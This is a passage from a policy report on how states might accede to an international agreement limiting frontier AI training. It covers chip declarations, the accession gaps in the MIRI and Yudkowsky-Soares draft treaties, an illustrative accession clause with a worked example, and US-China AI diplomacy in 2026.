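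Military chips are the hardest case. Exempting them would let a government shield any chip from inspection by transferring it to the army, but including them might keep the most important states out. As a compromise, states could include military chips in their declared total but let inspectors visit military sites only under special rules, with equipment covered and an escort present. Inspectors could then at least compare the total with suppliers' records.

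### Chips abroad and rented chips

A company based in one country can own chips in a second and rent them over the internet to a customer in a third. If each member declared only the chips on its own territory, these chips would go unreported if the second state had not joined. If members instead declared only the chips their companies owned, inspectors would know who owned the chips but might have no right to visit them.

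The safest rule is to have each member list all the chips on its territory and, separately, those its companies own abroad, with any overlap marked so that no chip is counted twice. Neither list would identify a member that owned few chips but rented many, so cloud companies would also have to report large rentals, including the customer's identity and country. This is closer to a declaration of use, and companies would probably resist it more strongly.

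### Privately owned chips

Most AI chips belong to companies, so a government can't declare them unless it can make their owners report them. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem. Its members must declare certain private chemical plants as well as their own weapons, and must pass the laws needed to carry out the convention. An AI agreement could make a reporting law a condition of entry, and the admitting body could easily check that the law existed before reviewing any declared chip totals.

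Covering small owners would still be a burden. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which many businesses and universities could afford. A lower reporting threshold would make declarations more complete, but far more people would have to fill in forms, and their mistakes would create new gaps.

### Thresholds that age

A limit measured in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips, since a chip that does four times as much work as an H100 counts as four, but not for better software. Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained with a given amount of computing rises quickly as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result halved every year, a 16-chip cluster could do after two years what had taken 64 chips.

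Negotiators could let a technical body lower the threshold without amending the whole treaty. Existing declarations would then omit chips below the old threshold, so members would have to file new declarations by a set date. Applicants could make updates easier by declaring the number of chips of each model instead of a single converted total. If members later changed the conversion rates, inspectors could recalculate the old figures without asking every government to recount its chips.

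## What proposed AI treaties say about new members

Two detailed drafts of a treaty to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) have no article on admitting new members, so neither could require applicants to declare their compute. The Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement have accession clauses, but neither agreement limits how capable a model may be.

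### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote the more recent of the two drafts, dated November 2025, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft bases its limits on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model.

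| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the ban would prohibit training runs as large as some that companies had already completed. Clusters above the 16-H100 limit would have to be in declared, monitored facilities.

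MIRI's *Summary* describes a bilateral agreement for other nations to join later. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and it might never have more than two members. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections.

The plan depends on those other nations. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, they expect the next country would catch up within a couple of years.

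None of the draft's 15 articles explains how a third country becomes a party, and none covers signature, ratification or the depositary. Several deadlines run from the agreement's entry into force, but no article specifies what brings it into force. These omissions affect how the other articles would work, though it would be unfair to expect finished final clauses in a text offered as an illustration for governments to negotiate and revise.

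### What treaty law would supply

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has default rules for some of this. (The United States never ratified that convention, but accepts much of it as customary law.)

Under Article 24, a treaty with no rule on entry into force takes effect once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. That would be simple if only the United States and China negotiated, but if 40 governments took part, any one of them could keep the agreement from taking effect by failing to ratify it. Without a depositary, the states would have to send their instruments directly to one another.

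A newcomer could try to accede under Article 15 by showing that the negotiating states had agreed to let it in. The draft offers some evidence of this, because it distinguishes throughout between the United States and China and the "Parties" in general, which would be odd if those two were the only parties there would ever be. The proposal also says that the coalition should grow to include as many countries as possible. But it wasn't written by governments, and an expectation that others will join doesn't give any particular state a right to do so.

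That leaves the consent of every existing party. The third member would need two consents, and the fortieth would need 39.

The Council could fix this problem because the draft lets it amend the agreement by consensus, without the approval of any other party. The United States and China could therefore add an accession article at any time and on any terms, provided they both agreed. Whether or not they did, the other parties would have no vote on who joined.

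Joining the agreement is separate from joining the Council. The draft names the two "initial" Council members but has no procedure for adding a third. Adding one would change the governance structure, which requires an amendment that both members approve. Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or leverage over AI might get seats, but deliberately leave the choice to negotiation. They also want few members, so that the Council can change the rules quickly. Each additional seat would add another veto over amendments, including any about accession. In the meantime, the Council could invite selected parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they wouldn't have a vote.

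### What a newcomer would accept

The draft does not provide for negotiated terms, so a new party would presumably accept the text as it stood on the day it joined. It would also be bound by the Council's later amendments, because the draft departs from the default rule that an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

The text treats Council members and other parties differently. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, unfiltered, including registers of other members' chips. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, but a newcomer couldn't. In return, a newcomer would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which only Council members fund.

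To leave, a party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The NPT has no comparable requirement that a departing state surrender its reactors. For a government with many chips, the exit requirement may be a stronger reason not to join than inspections are, because a later withdrawal would put its computing industry at risk.

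Membership gives a country access to AI chips, because chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment have no such presumption, and the Council must approve each one by consensus after assessing the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

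This is the draft's closest equivalent to screening an applicant, though it happens after a state has joined. The approach has some appeal because a state could join easily without automatically receiving the most dangerous benefit. However, the United States and China both have their own chip industries, and either could refuse a sale for commercial reasons and cite a risk of withdrawal as the justification.

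### Deadlines that have already passed

Each party must submit a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. If the agreement entered into force on 1 January 2028, the registers would be due by 30 April, and a state that joined in 2030 would already have missed the deadline. Read literally, the article would put that state in breach on its first day as a party. A more lenient reading would leave it with no fixed deadline, apart from the duty to update a register every 90 days.

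The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by counting from the day the convention enters into force *for the state concerned*. The same wording would fix the MIRI draft. Without it, a new member could buy chips with a presumption of approval before declaring the ones it already owned. The technical body has to authorise each transfer, so it could insist on seeing the register first, but the draft does not require it to.

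Models that a state trains before joining are a harder problem. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't normally apply to what a state did before the treaty bound it. A country could stay out, train a model with 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred times the limit), and then join without breaking any rule. The draft would restrict further training of that model, but it has no rule on whether a late joiner may keep using it. The general expectation behind the draft is that existing models will keep running under supervision.

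Founders would also have models they trained before joining, but they would have stopped training while a later applicant continued. A government could therefore gain an advantage by waiting. An entry condition could require an applicant to disclose the models it trained before joining and submit them for testing, or to stop its large training runs from the day it applied.

### Pressure on states that stay out

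Countries that wait to join would, however, have less access to AI chips. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone else. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the main processors in modern phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

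Article I can't bind non-members, even though its wording implies that it does. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. Members can agree to cut off an outsider's supplies, but the outsider wouldn't breach the agreement by running the chips it already has.

The draft relies on pressure for that. Article XII lets parties act against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Parties would normally begin with sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council, and use cyber operations and military strikes only as a last resort. The stated legal basis is the right of self-defence, including pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers would dispute such a broad reading.

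The dispute matters for accession because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty procured by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. A government that joined to avoid air strikes could later argue that it had never been bound. The practical risk seems modest, since Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avert air strikes and its membership has stood. Trade restrictions don't raise the same problem, because Article 52 covers only force. Members therefore have a reason to rely on the chip rules to bring states in, and to keep military threats out of accession talks.

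### Taiwan in the MIRI draft

According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. They point to Taiwan's arrangement on nuclear material as a precedent and don't propose making Taiwan a party. Under that arrangement, Taiwan stays outside the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept inspections of its factories.

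The side arrangement would spare China from treating Taiwan as a state, but it doesn't fit easily with the rest of the draft. If Taiwan is outside every party's territory, sales of chipmaking equipment to TSMC are subject to a presumption of denial. If it is part of China, as the Chinese government maintains, China would have to declare and consolidate chips it doesn't control. The arrangement would need its own exception from the trade rules, and the United States and China would both have to accept it.

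### The treaty published with the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Like the MIRI draft, it has no accession clause. The two drafts share much of their wording, including the training limits, the 16-chip threshold, the 120-day deadline and the trade rules. *A Tentative Draft* acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

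Every party would have a vote in a Conference of the Parties, which would set policy and adopt the budget. Five of the 15 seats on the Executive Council would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the Conference would elect the other ten members by region. A majority of the Council could order a challenge inspection anywhere, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. The agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

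A newcomer would therefore have much more influence than under the MIRI draft, though it would have to pay into the budget on a scale based on the UN's. Many governments would probably prefer this arrangement. It's less clear that the United States and China would, since each could lose a vote about inspecting its own data centres.

The missing accession clause would also be harder to add. Under the book's treaty, a third of the parties must support an amendment before anyone formally considers it, and then every party must accept it. With 40 parties, 14 would have to support considering an accession clause, and any one of the 40 could then defeat it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a government can't block it by doing nothing. Waldock's twelve-month rule would have worked in much the same way.

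The text leaves open two smaller questions that would arise as soon as states began to join. The first is whether a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its reserved seat if it hasn't joined the treaty. The second is which body must accept reservations. Because the treaty creates an international agency, the Vienna Convention would by default require acceptance by the agency's "competent organ", which could plausibly be either the Conference or the Council.

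### Entering through disclosure

Scher and colleagues also sketch a staged path to their agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, with data centre locations and capacities, and warn each other of large training runs.

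Other countries would join at this second stage, before any treaty existed. They would voluntarily disclose how many large data centres and models they had, using reporting formats that the United States and China had already tried out. Binding limits would follow only after the two powers had tested ways to verify them.

If a state had filed such reports for several years, members could check its record when it applied. The reports would be a low-effort form of self-assessment, a little like the OECD's Initial Memorandum. But members would learn little about a state that had chosen to report only its well-known data centres, and the sketch sets no consequence for a false report.

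### Certification, chips and middle powers

In 2023, before these drafts, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap, which would ban developing AI systems with more computing power than an agreed threshold. They left the enforcement agency to later negotiations, so there might have been nobody to examine an applicant's chips in the treaty's first years.

Another proposal from that year, *International Governance of Civilian AI* by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggested an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or AI projects, for meeting international oversight standards. States could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and restrict exports of specialised hardware to those jurisdictions. Adopting both restrictions could be a condition of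 certification.

Under this system, a country's access to markets and chips would depend on its current rules, so an organisation that could renew or withdraw certificates would keep some leverage after the country joined. The organisation could also hold founders and newcomers to the same standard, which the OECD doesn't do. But the proposal covers civilian AI, and certifying a country's civilian rules would reveal little about a military training project.

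*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, similarly ties access to domestic regulation. Its members would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe AI widely, and to use measures such as export controls on AI hardware to stop non-members from undercutting them. O'Keefe wanted the United States and its allies to lead. The promised benefits would give countries with few chips a reason to join. China, which makes some of its own AI chips, would have less to gain and might see the export controls as a continuation of American policy.

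*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, outlines an agreement that middle powers could found without the United States or China. It would aim to deter every country, including those two, from building superintelligence, and it could take effect before either of them joined. Its accession clause would matter even more than the one in the MIRI draft, because the two countries whose restraint the agreement most needed would be joining under rules that others had written. They would almost certainly ask for changes, and the founders would have to decide how much to concede.

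### The September 2026 call

A group of mostly middle powers has taken a first step, though it is far from a treaty. On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which President Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

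The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including two from Finland and the president of the European Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, possibly because another had joined. She noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

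The call remains open to endorsement by "leaders of other countries". It names nobody to receive endorsements and sets no criteria for new signatories or procedure for refusing them. These omissions do no harm in a political statement, because endorsing it gives a government no inspection rights or access to chips.

The proposed institution would need firmer membership rules, which the call does not specify. Its request to "UN member states" hints at who would take part, but requiring UN membership for entry would exclude Taiwan.

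Six governments signed a follow-up declaration on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had signed the original call in September, so France was the only new government. The declaration cites that call and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

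Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with four civil society signatories. American developers thus signed a text that their government had not. A treaty would bind those companies only through the governments that regulate them. The Paris declaration is also open to new endorsements, again without a stated procedure.

The table compares the two draft treaties and the September call on the five questions. "Default" means the answer that would apply under general treaty law.

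| Question | MIRI draft | Book's treaty | September 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Unanswered, though the authors want as many countries as possible | Unanswered | Leaders of other countries |
| Who decides? | Unanswered. Default: every party, unless the Council adds a clause | Unanswered. Default: every party | Unanswered |
| On what terms? | The text as the Council has amended it, with no entry conditions | The text as it stands, with no entry conditions | The published statement |
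| When is the state bound? | Unanswered, and the 120-day deadline ignores late joiners | Unanswered, with the same deadline problem | Never, because the call isn't legally binding |
| Towards whom? | Unanswered. Default: all other parties | Unanswered. Default: all other parties | Nobody |

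## Choosing entry terms for a frontier AI agreement

The right entry terms depend on what the agreement is for. If members only share safety information, such as incident reports and methods for testing models, a state that stays out does the others little harm. Almost any state could join by depositing an instrument of accession, as long as members could withhold their most sensitive material from governments they distrust.

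If an agreement monitors large training runs, its members would want a newcomer to declare its compute and accept inspections, because they can't follow training on chips they don't know about. Even an applicant with poor records would be worth admitting, since inspectors can learn more about a member than about an outsider. If the agreement instead limits what developers may train, one capable state outside it can undo the effect of everyone else's restraint, so members badly need that state to join. They also have to decide what happens to the models it trained before joining.

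Good entry terms can't make up for a badly chosen limit. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors proved beyond doubt that a model stayed below a set number of calculations, governments would still need a separate analysis to know whether that made anyone safer.

### Four kinds of applicant

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The US government has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. France has Mistral.

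A state with frontier developers could pass every check on its chips and still join with a model that the agreement would have banned. It should have to disclose its existing models, stop training runs above the agreement's limit from the day it applies, and have a law that lets it enforce both requirements. The United States would probably need new legislation. Its executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

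Requiring such a state to delete its best models would probably lead it to stay out and keep training. But letting it go on improving them freely would give other governments a reason to apply late too. Entry for such a state should also take less than a year, because the computing needed for a given result may fall quickly. If it halves every year, it would fall to a sixteenth over four years, roughly the OECD's average accession time, and to about a thousandth over the WTO's ten years.

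A country may host large data centres without having a frontier developer of its own. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group tracked, the United States had about three-quarters and China about 15%. But Malaysia and the Gulf states have been building quickly. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, enough to power about 3.6 million H100 chips.

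A country that hosts data centers has to declare foreign-owned chips and large rentals, and let inspectors into the buildings. If the terms are too strict, customers may move to a host outside the agreement, but if they are too loose, companies could use a member country for training that other members forbid. Entry should take months, because large clusters can be built that quickly. In 2024, xAI set up a cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis in roughly four months.

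Hosts would also ask whether membership replaced American export controls or added to them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Baker and colleagues suggest that governments able to verify how buyers use exported chips might not need bans on whole countries. Relief from such bans would be a valuable benefit to offer a host.

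Makers of chips and chipmaking equipment matter mainly because inspectors need their sales records to check everyone else's declarations. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest chip patterns. These applicants should hand over sales records with serial numbers and accept the agreement's rules on sales to outsiders.

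Excluding a chip-making country over a lesser requirement would weaken checks on every member it supplies. But admitting it without its sales records would give it a protected market and leave its customers' purchases hidden. An advanced chip plant takes years to build, so admission could take about a year without a new producer appearing in that time. Existing plants would keep shipping during the process, so the applicant should have to preserve its records from the day it applies.

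Most states have little compute to declare and few officials to spare for an accession, so long questionnaires would mostly keep out harmless members. These states also need a reason to join. Participants in a July 2026 meeting that Brookings summarised said many signatories of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, wanted reassurance about continued access to American frontier models. A promise of such access might attract more small states than a right to buy chips would. Entry could take only weeks once a state's parliament had approved it, but the terms must cover what happens if a company later builds a large data centre in that state.

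### An illustrative clause

The clause below was written for this report, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It assumes an agreement that monitors training runs above 10²⁵ calculations and bans runs above some higher limit. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. "The Agency" is the agreement's inspectorate.

> **Accession**
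>
> 1. Any State may accede to this Agreement. The Agency may agree with the authorities of any other territory that they will apply the Agreement's rules there.
>
> 2. A State with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents on its territory accedes by depositing an instrument of accession and a signed statement of the number it has. The Agreement enters into force for that State 30 days later. If the number reaches 1,000, the State shall submit the items in paragraph 3 within 90 days.
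>
> 3. Any other State shall apply to the Agency and submit:
> (a) a declaration of all AI chips on its territory and all those its companies own abroad;
> (b) a list of the models its developers have trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations;
> (c) a law that requires chip owners and developers to report to its government; and
> (d) its consent to inspections, and to the limits in this Agreement, from the date of the application.
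>
> 4. Within 120 days the Agency shall publish an opinion, on the evidence it then has, on whether the application is accurate and complete. The opinion shall state the size of any unexplained gap. Each day on which the applicant withholds information or access extends the Agency's deadline by one day.
>
> 5. The applicant may accede 60 days after the opinion unless more than half of all Parties object in writing. An objection counts only if it cites a finding in the opinion that:
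> (a) the unexplained gap exceeds 500 H100-equivalents;
> (b) the applicant refused an inspection;
> (c) the applicant's law does not allow it to carry out the Agreement; or
> (d) the applicant has exceeded a limit since it applied.
>
> 6. The applicant shall deposit its instrument within 180 days of the date on which it may first accede under paragraph 5. The Agreement enters into force for it 30 days after the deposit, and every deadline in the Agreement runs for it from that date of entry into force.
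>
> 7. A new Party may vote and receive incident reports at once. A Party that acceded under paragraph 2 may also buy AI chips at once, up to the limit in that paragraph. Any other new Party may buy AI chips after the Agency completes a further inspection, and chipmaking equipment after another 12 months with no unresolved finding. While a Party refuses an inspection, it loses these rights but keeps its obligations.
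>
> 8. The Agency shall review the figures in this article every year. A new figure takes effect after 90 days unless more than half of all Parties object. If a new figure brings a Party within paragraph 3, that Party has a further 90 days to submit the items listed there.

**Paragraph 1** opens the agreement to every state, so an applicant doesn't need an invitation. The second sentence is meant to let Taiwan accept inspections and provide records without anyone treating it as a state. Pax Silica is a small precedent, since Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement. But China took no part in that group and might well oppose this sentence.

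Paragraph 2 sets out the short route for states below the threshold. A thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed would need nearly ten months to perform 10²⁵ calculations, so such a state can't easily carry out a run that the agreement monitors. The depositary only has to check that the signed statement came with the instrument. If the statement is false, the state is a party in breach, and inspectors can visit. The last sentence of paragraph 2 deals with a company that moves a large cluster to a small member.

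**Paragraph 3** requires a state with more compute to make its disclosures before it joins. Item (a) covers chips at home and abroad because companies often own chips in one country and run them from another. Members learn from item (b) which models the applicant already has. Item (c) is necessary because most of the chips are private property. Item (d) applies the limits while the applicant waits, so a slow procedure doesn't give it extra time to train models. The founders should have to submit the same four items before the agreement enters into force, so that every member meets the same requirements.

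Paragraph 4 sets a date because inspectors can nearly always find another question to ask. On that date they report what they know, including what they couldn't explain. The last sentence stops an applicant from running out the 120 days by delaying inspectors. Much of the early work would rely on people. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing data-centre staff and looking for inconsistencies in their accounts. This needs no new technology, but skilled liars could defeat it.

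Under paragraph 5, an applicant is admitted unless enough members object. In an agreement with 40 parties, that would take 21 objections. Each objection must cite a finding on one of four subjects, which an official can check without judging anyone's motives. The 500-chip tolerance is deliberately a fixed number rather than a percentage. Five hundred H100s would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ calculations.

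**Paragraph 6** gives parliaments six months. It also counts a new party's deadlines from that party's own entry, which avoids a problem in the MIRI draft, where a state that joins late has already missed its first deadline.

**Paragraph 7** releases benefits in stages. Parties get a vote early because a state is unlikely to accept binding limits without a say in how they change. Chipmaking equipment comes last because a country could use it to build its own chip industry and then leave the agreement. A refusal automatically suspends a party's rights but not its obligations. Negotiators could add access to frontier models to the first stage.

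Paragraph 8 lets the figures change without an amendment that every party must accept. Members can stop a change only if most of them object within 90 days.

### A data-centre host applies

Suppose the agreement has 40 parties in 2028. The applicant has five large data centres, mostly American-owned, and no frontier developer. For simplicity, each of its chips counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Date | What happens |
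|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The country applies and declares 180,000 chips. Inspections and limits apply from this day. |
| 14 April | The Agency compares the declaration with suppliers' records, which suggest 182,600 chips. |
| May and June | Inspectors find 2,300 of the missing chips in a warehouse. One data-centre owner keeps them out for 20 days. |
| 19 July | The Agency publishes its opinion, 20 days after the original deadline of 29 June. The gap is 300 chips. |
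| 17 September | The time for objections ends. Six parties have objected, citing the 20 days as a refused inspection. |
| 15 November | The country deposits its instrument. |
| 15 December | It becomes a party, with a vote and incident reports. |
| 15 March 2029 | The Agency completes a further inspection, and the country may buy chips. |
| 15 March 2030 | It may buy chipmaking equipment if no finding is unresolved. |

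The country becomes a party nine and a half months after applying. If its parliament used the full 180 days, the country would become a party on 15 April 2029. With the computing needed for a given result halving every year, that amount would fall by about 42% in nine and a half months, a real change but one the yearly review could handle.

The inspection schedule is tight but plausible for five sites. If 500 of the 180,000 entries were false, inspectors would have to check about 1,080 serial numbers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

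The start is the least realistic part, because the country would have to pass a reporting law and make foreign companies count their chips before it could apply. That could easily take another year, and none of the limits would apply to the country in that time. Members could help by publishing a model law and letting governments test their declarations with the Agency in private.

### Three rival designs

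There is a reasonable case for fully open entry to a treaty that restricts its members. A government that joins accepts a burden, so the other members seldom gain by refusing it. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty could subject a state to inspections from the day it became a party. It could also withhold chips and equipment until inspectors had finished. A hostile new member would then gain little at first beyond a vote and some incident reports. If members trusted their inspectors, the months of screening in the illustrative clause might only delay a state's full accountability under the treaty.

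There is a practical argument for a founders' veto. The United States and China together had about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate, so an agreement that included both, even an unfair one, would restrain far more of it than a fair agreement without them. They would also give inspectors detailed lists of their data centres, so they could reasonably want control over which governments could later send staff to the inspectorate or vote on its rules.

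With individually negotiated terms, members could tailor the conditions of entry to the few applicants that matter most. Perhaps a dozen states have very large clusters or make equipment that others can't replace, and their problems have little in common. One might have secret military chips, while another might have foreign-owned data centres. An accession protocol could address each problem directly, and with so few hard negotiations, joining might not take as long as it does at the WTO. Members could also ask an applicant to retire a particular model, which is difficult to write into a general rule.

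| Hard case | Open entry | Founders' veto | Negotiated terms | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival power applies late | Joins at once with the models it has | One founder can keep it out | Members can bargain over its models while it keeps training | Must observe the limits from the day it applies, but keeps its models |
| A founder objects for unrelated reasons | Can't block | Blocks | Blocks if members decide by consensus | Can't block alone |
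| The declaration is incomplete | Joins, and may be in breach | Founders can overlook the gap or use it | Members can agree on a repair plan | A majority can refuse if the gap exceeds 500 chips |
| Efficient training makes the threshold obsolete | No entry threshold, but the main limits age | Founders can update it if they agree | Older protocols may keep old figures | Yearly review |

The late rival is the hardest case. Under the illustrative clause, members couldn't refuse it simply because they feared it, so its application would succeed if it met the conditions. But the clause only requires it to disclose the models it trained outside the agreement. The agreement's main text would have to settle whether it could keep using them. Negotiated terms would handle this better if the rival were willing to bargain, but it might not be. A state with a much stronger model than anyone else's would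 have little reason to give it up, and it could keep training for as long as the talks lasted.

The clause works best against a founder with an unrelated grievance, because holding up an applicant to win concessions, as Turkey did with Sweden, would need the support of 20 other governments. The founder would probably put pressure on the Agency instead. It could delay the Agency's budget, withhold sales records or supply misleading intelligence so that the Agency reported a large gap in its opinion. Publishing the evidence behind each finding would help, but intelligence services often won't allow that. The applicant should at least see the claim and have time to answer it.

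The clause allows favouritism in how parties treat incomplete declarations. If 1,000 of an applicant's chips are unaccounted for, more than half the parties must still choose to object, and they may not do so against a friend. Automatic refusal would be more even-handed, but it would also keep out a country whose only fault is poor paperwork. The delay before chip purchases is a partial safeguard. All four designs fail if the missing chips appear in neither the supply records nor the buildings inspectors visit. In that case, open entry does the least harm in one respect, because it never gave anyone an official opinion to rely on.

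Yearly reviews can't keep a compute threshold useful forever. If the computing needed for a given result halves each year, the 1,000-chip threshold must fall to 125 after three years and about 16 after six to keep the same effect. By then almost any country with a well-equipped university would be above it, so the short route would be useless. Negotiators would need a different kind of rule, perhaps one based on what a model can do. As an example, Baker and colleagues describe requiring tests for whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Such a rule would work better for regulating developers than for deciding which countries can join, because an applicant with no models could still have the chips to train one.

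### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The United States and China moved quickly on AI diplomacy in the autumn of 2026, but so far only on sharing information. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed to set up the alert system and continue the dialogue.

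The United States and China announced their dialogue on AI in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. But the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called it the AI Dialogue. The difference is harmless in a press release, but in a treaty that limited superintelligence, American and Chinese officials could mean quite different things by the word.

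Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military operation", which are very different promises. Someone would have to write down which promise was made before an applicant could accede to it.

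Binding limits look much further away. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" to manage carefully, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026) and urged governments to keep technology development open (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). His position may mean support for safety rules, but it's hard to reconcile with a treaty that restricts chip sales to outsiders.

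The main difficulty with the illustrative clause would be its most valuable benefit, the right to buy chips, which Washington kept out of the September talks. Bessent said on 20 November that the most advanced AI chip China could buy was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they developed their own. He thought China was probably many years behind, but its government may not agree. If China doesn't expect to depend on American chips, the right to buy them won't persuade it to accept inspectors.

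The two governments also seem to want other countries to join in different ways. In May, Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Under that approach, newcomers would presumably accept the text as written. China's own organisation, WAICO, is open to any state that its members approve. Each government would probably resist a procedure that let 40 smaller countries admit a state it opposed.

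For now, the most likely agreement is one to share incident reports and testing methods, and an open clause would suit it well. The United States and China could let other countries join the alert channel by sending a notice and naming a contact, while keeping secret material between themselves. Even this depends on a fairly fragile relationship. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they planned to meet again in Miami in December.

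A serious accident or attack could change what governments will accept. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that produced deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Governments negotiating in a hurry would probably choose a founders' veto, because the clause is familiar and short.

If the United States and China insisted on a veto, they could have one over new parties' access to chipmaking equipment instead of over admission. Paragraph 7 would then require their consent before a new party received this last benefit. Either country could still delay that access because of a grievance, but it could not stop the agreement's limits from applying to the new party's data centres. The United States would give up little of the control it has today, since it already decides which countries may buy American equipment.
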